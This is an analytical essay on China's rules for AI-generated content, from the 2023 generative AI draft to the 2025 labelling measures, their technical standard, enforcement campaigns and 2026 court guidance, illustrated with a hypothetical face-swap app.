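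The April draft is a less perfect example. In *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, Huang and Curl argued that earlier rules had dealt with harmful outputs, while the draft also required models to be accurate, follow a particular worldview and avoid discrimination. The worldview requirement was not new, since the Deep Synthesis Provisions already demanded "the correct political direction". But requiring everything a model generated to be true went much further than banning fake news, and the CAC could not simply have copied that requirement from its older rules.

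Sheehan puts more emphasis on political control than Daum does. He calls information control "a central goal" of all three sets of rules (on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI). He says the overriding aim is to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, and that political and social stability follow from control over information. He also takes other aims seriously, including dealing with AI's social and economic effects and helping China lead in the technology.

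Daum's account of how officials write rules, by reusing what they have, is compatible with Sheehan's account of why they chose online content as their first target. When Daum listed the government's core concerns, he too began with content that could cause instability, and he described personal information and data security as more recent additions. But his five headings could suggest that censorship mattered no more than the other concerns, and Sheehan's ranking fits the Deep Synthesis Provisions better. The duty to prompt users about consent appears in one clause of one article, while the duties to screen, record and report forbidden content appear in much of the text.

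### Disturbances and the chilling effect

Schaefer expected the April draft to push Chinese companies towards narrow business uses, such as a car maker training a model on its own customer data. Daum argued against this, partly as devil's advocate. He said AI content would keep appearing all over Chinese social media because people wanted it and because foreign and illegitimate tools would be hard to keep out. His main reason was that Chinese speech rules treat disturbances, rather than the content itself, as the problem.

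As evidence, Daum cited 2013 rules on online rumours. These extended the offence of "picking quarrels", originally aimed at trouble in the street, to the internet by treating it as a public place. They required a serious result, such as harm to social stability or embarrassment to the country abroad. He expected the authorities to apply the AI rules in the same way, to cases that caused real trouble.

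Daum thought the rules could still do harm. People who share harmless information cannot know in advance what will cause trouble, so some keep quiet. He compared the rules to a shotgun the government keeps ready, because they reduce the activity without stopping it altogether.

This was a prediction about enforcement, and he offered no AI cases to support it. The written rules are stricter. The April draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), forbids false information and violent or obscene material outright, and lists content that may upset the social order separately. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions likewise bans fake news whether or not anyone believed it. The distinction probably protects users more than companies. The authorities may well ignore a false flood report that nobody watches, but Article 10 still requires Swapreel to deal with it once the company finds it.

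### Quick repairs and long-term plans

Near the end of the conversation, Daum warned against treating every Chinese document on AI as equally important. He called the April draft "a band aid", put out quickly to deal with a problem that had just emerged. He contrasted it with long-term plans, such as those for a regulated data market and for a national network for sharing computing power, which Schaefer had described. He said foreign governments and journalists tended to focus on whatever was newest and miss the difference.

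The description suits the April draft much better than the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The CAC published the draft less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The Provisions came almost four years after the first viral face swap, and they looked hasty mainly because ChatGPT appeared within days of the final text.

Sheehan accepts that the CAC issues new rules to fill gaps in old ones, but he thinks the rules build on each other more than "band aid" suggests, because officials learned about the technology as they went and could reuse the algorithm filing system each time. He thought the separate rules were leading towards a general AI law, and in June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin drafting one. Three years later, ChinaFile's contributors were still discussing drafts by academics, and one contributor said it was uncertain whether these would ever become official regulation.

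## The labelling rules of 2025 and their enforcement to late 2026

With no general AI law in place, the CAC kept adding narrower rules. In March 2025, the CAC, the broadcasting regulator and the two ministries that had co-signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions issued the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures), which took effect on 1 September 2025. China Law Translate translated the 14 articles, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces that translation.

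The Labelling Measures build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which remain in force. Article 4 specifies how to apply the visible label required by Article 17 of the Provisions, and Article 5 does the same for the technical label required by Article 16. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies sizes, durations and file formats. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full. The standard took effect on the same day as the Measures. After the generative AI rules of 2023, by contrast, companies waited several months for the document that told them how to test their models, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026).

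China Law Translate's wording has also improved. Its 2025 translation calls the technical labels "implicit" and the visible ones "explicit", and refers to Articles 16 and 17 by number, so English readers can now tell what "symbols" meant in its version of Article 16. The standard gives the two labels the same purposes that Daum gave them in 2023.

### The visible label

Article 4 applies to services in "the situations of the first paragraph of Article 17", so it keeps the condition about confusing the public. Neither set of rules defines confusion, but an appendix to the standard lists typical services that may cause it, including text-to-image tools, music generators, text-to-video tools and, as the last item, any service that generates or significantly alters content. If all of these count as confusing, the condition excludes almost nothing, and the rules nearly match the draft of January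 2022, which had no such condition. The appendix is only informative, so a company could still argue that its obvious cartoons need no label.

For Swapreel, the standard defines "conspicuous" in measurable terms. The notice must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generated or synthesised. It must appear at the edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds, in letters at least 5% as high as the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so someone who starts watching late may never see one.

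Text and audio services can use lighter labels. A text service can use a small superscript "AI", and an audio service can play a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI", although few listeners are likely to recognise it.

The site's English translation of the rule for video has a possibly important error where it puts labels on "starting screens of at appropriate positions around the video playback area". If "of" should be "or", Swapreel could put the notice beside the player and leave the video itself unlabelled. The standard doesn't allow that, because it requires the notice in the opening frame.

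Schaefer had worried that a chatbot's notice would be lost when a user copied the answer. Article 4 only partly deals with this. A service that lets users download, reproduce or export content must ensure that the files contain a visible label. But a chatbot may put its notice in the interface rather than the answer, and a few copied paragraphs are arguably not a file.

Users can also ask for a copy without a visible label. Under Article 9, the provider may agree once its service agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A Swapreel user could get a clip for an advertisement this way, but the file would still carry the technical label because the exception covers only the visible one.

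### The technical label

The standard requires a field in the file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file) whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. If a Swapreel user downloads a clip and posts it on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, the entries should look like this:

| Entry | What it holds | In this clip |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for generated, 2 for possibly generated, 3 for suspected | 1 |
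| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that made the content | Swapreel's company |
| ProduceID | That service's own number for the item | Swapreel's number for the clip |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform carrying it | Bilibili |
| PropagateID | The platform's own number for the item | Bilibili's number for the post |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature | Possibly nothing |

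The required entries do not include the user's name. To get it, officials would presumably take the clip's number to Swapreel and ask for the account behind it, which would work only while the company still had the logs. This is close to Daum's picture of a record that the authorities consult after something has gone wrong.

The label is also less complete and less durable than it could have been. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau that turns policy into technical requirements. Yu says the metadata names only the most recent platform, because a full history would cost platforms more to store and process. A clip that moves from Bilibili to Weibo therefore loses Bilibili's name. Regulators also chose metadata over digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound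 itself, because of cost, and Article 5 only encourages watermarks. Yu accepts that the industry regards them as robust, but says they are too complex for many small and medium-sized sites.

### What platforms must check

Article 6 gives the platforms that carry content their own duties in three cases. If a platform such as Bilibili finds metadata identifying a clip as AI-generated, it must add a notice telling viewers so. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the clip as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it may be. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that the clip is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform must also write its own details into the file.

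The second notice is oddly weak, since the uploader has already said the clip is synthetic. The translation makes it slightly odder by rendering the same Chinese verb, 声明, as "assert" in Article 6 and "declare" in Article 10.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* that platforms must actively detect unlabelled content, but Yu says that the system does not require detection, because many platforms lack the ability. The wording of Article 6 favours Yu's reading. A platform must check the metadata, but the third case applies only once it has detected something. No binding rule sets an accuracy target, as Qian points out, so a platform with a poor detector could miss most synthetic videos and still argue that it had complied.

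Article 7 requires app stores to ask, before an app launches, whether it offers generative AI and, if it does, to review its labelling materials. Under Article 12, Swapreel must also submit its labelling materials when it files its algorithm or goes through a security assessment.

### The unknowing reposter

In 2023 Daum asked whether he would be liable for reposting AI text that had already lost its label. Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bans removing, altering or hiding labels by technical means and does not mention intent. Article 10 of the Labelling Measures bans doing so "maliciously" (恶意). It also bans faking labels and supplying tools or services for any of these acts.

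Daum would not be liable under Article 10 for removing a label, because he removed nothing and meant no harm. Schaefer, who in the example copied the text without its notice, is in a better position than before, because carelessness does not normally count as malice.

But the same article creates a duty that Daum might break without knowing it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. As written, this duty applies regardless of malice or knowledge. Officials can therefore decide whether to punish people who did not know the content was AI-generated, though doing so would be strange and probably uncommon. It is also unclear whether sharing someone else's post counts as publishing.

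Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions still applies. Yu calls the Labelling Measures a "normative document", which in Chinese law normally ranks below a departmental rule such as the Provisions. If so, Article 10 of the Measures cannot narrow Article 18. Someone who uses software to erase a watermark because it spoils a holiday card might then breach Article 18 without breaching Article 10. The lower rank may also explain why the Measures set no penalties of their own. Article 13 instead refers officials to other laws and rules, much as Article 22 of the Provisions did.

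### How companies and users have behaved

SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025) reports that WeChat and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, introduced labelling features on the day the rules took effect. Five months later, Yu wrote that the main platforms had "largely complied". According to the preliminary totals he cited for the first four months, AI services such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million.

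These numbers are good evidence that companies built the labelling systems, but little evidence of how well the systems work, because they do not include content that went unlabelled. The gap between the two totals is not evidence of failure, since many chatbot answers never leave the chat.

Yu also claims that the system has effectively narrowed the space for false information, but he gives no measurement of false information before or after. He also cites a survey that the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee conducted one month after the system started. In the survey, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu does not report the sample size or how the secretariat chose the respondents. Even a perfect survey would measure only what people noticed and believed, so it would miss unlabelled fakes that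 respondents did not recognise.

Qian, writing nearly ten months after the rules took effect, found more uneven practice, with companies treating the exception in Article 9 as a commercial choice. One video service from ByteDance, which owns Douyin, points users to the unmarked option and explains the legal conditions. On another, Dreamina, only paying users get output without a watermark. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves visible watermarks off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Article 9 doesn't forbid charging for an unmarked copy, but doing so gives a company a reason to make its visible labels annoying.

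Platforms have failed to label many AI videos. In February 2026, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled ones on Rednote, a social media app also known as Xiaohongshu. Qian found many more on Rednote and WeChat in early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun. These spot checks had no reported sample or count, so they show that unlabelled AI videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI videos lacked labels.

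The technical evidence suggests why. Ordinary handling of a file can accidentally strip out its metadata, and people who want to remove labels can easily find tools for it, despite the ban in Article 10. The platform then has to use software to guess from the content whether AI was involved. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on pictures made entirely by AI but 55% on real pictures that AI had partly edited. A Swapreel clip, which puts a new face into a genuine film scene, is closer to the partly edited pictures. Detectors trained on one image model can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on pictures from newer models.

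Platforms also flag human work by mistake. Qian reports complaints from people who wrote their own posts in a popular format, and from digital artists who now livestream themselves drawing to prove they are human. Nobody has published an error rate for the platforms, but even a low one would affect many posts. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day, so if people wrote 8 million of them and the software wrongly flagged 1%, it would put a notice on 80,000 human posts a day.

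The 2025 rules can make such a mistake last longer, because the platform must also record its suspicion in the file, where it can remain when the picture is shared elsewhere. The rules create no separate procedure for correcting the mistake, so an artist would have to use the appeals channel that Article 12 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires.

### Enforcement campaigns

The CAC mostly enforces the rules through periodic campaigns. Qian finds that the CAC mainly checks whether AI services meet the filing and labelling requirements and whether platforms remove offending material, while the police mostly pursue people who use AI to spread false news. One CAC campaign cleared 960,000 items in two months, equivalent to less than 1% of the videos that people upload to the Chinese internet in a single day.

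The 2026 campaign was larger. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that by 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. These figures cover much more than missing labels, since the campaign also targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. Xinhua gives no separate figure for labelling.

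The official totals are also hard to compare. In July, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) had already reported that a "recent crackdown" cleared more than 6 million pieces of illegal information and over 14,000 AI products. The content figure is higher than the September total, so the two reports probably describe different campaigns or use different counting methods.

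Daum had expected the authorities to concentrate on content that caused real trouble. The police work against false news seems to fit this, at least as Qian describes it. The CAC's campaigns fit less well, since it seems unlikely that each of 5.61 million items had caused a disturbance, and the regulator also made app stores recheck apps already on sale. The police may never contact an ordinary user about an unlabelled clip, but the platform still has good reason to remove it.

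### The courts

In March 2026, a Beijing court held a user liable over AI-generated videos he or she had posted about a dead livestreaming host. China Daily reports that the videos falsely claimed the host depended on pills and alcohol and had to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation and won an apology and compensation. The court said that users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it, and noted that the defendant had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. The defendant had made the videos, so the case does not resolve Daum's question about someone who merely reposts.

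The Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Their 24 articles cover subjects from copyright to self-driving cars, and ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) reports that they prohibit the unauthorised digital "resurrection" of the dead. Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) says they apply existing laws, including the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Judges are now using the method Daum described in 2023.

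For Swapreel, the important part is the consent rule. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) summarises it as a ban on using AI to create or distribute a recognisable digital replica of someone's face or voice without that person's consent. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, Swapreel only had to prompt its user to get a colleague's consent. The guidelines make clear that a user who ignores the prompt can be liable to the colleague. A visible label would probably be no defence, since labelling the clip as synthetic doesn't give the colleague any say. It is harder to determine whether the actor whose face disappears is still "recognisable" from the rest of the scene.

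The company can also be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it that its system has generated infringing content. Users are liable if they deliberately induce a system to produce such content. A victim can ask for an injunction where waiting would cause serious harm that is hard to repair, as with a fake sexual video. The Beijing Internet Court had already held in April 2024 that cloning an identifiable voice without consent can infringe a person's rights.

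The guidelines cover distribution as well as creation, so someone who reposts a face-swapped clip of a real person could face a claim from that person, regardless of how the labelling rules apply to the missing notice. It is unclear from Xinhua's summary whether it matters that the reposter thought the clip was real.

### Daum's later comments

Daum does not seem to have published an overview of the Labelling Measures like his April 2023 overview of the generative AI draft. His site has kept translating AI rules, including the CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like AI services, according to ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*.

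That draft would require a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raises self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite Daum's objection to this, which is unrelated to labelling. He says a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.
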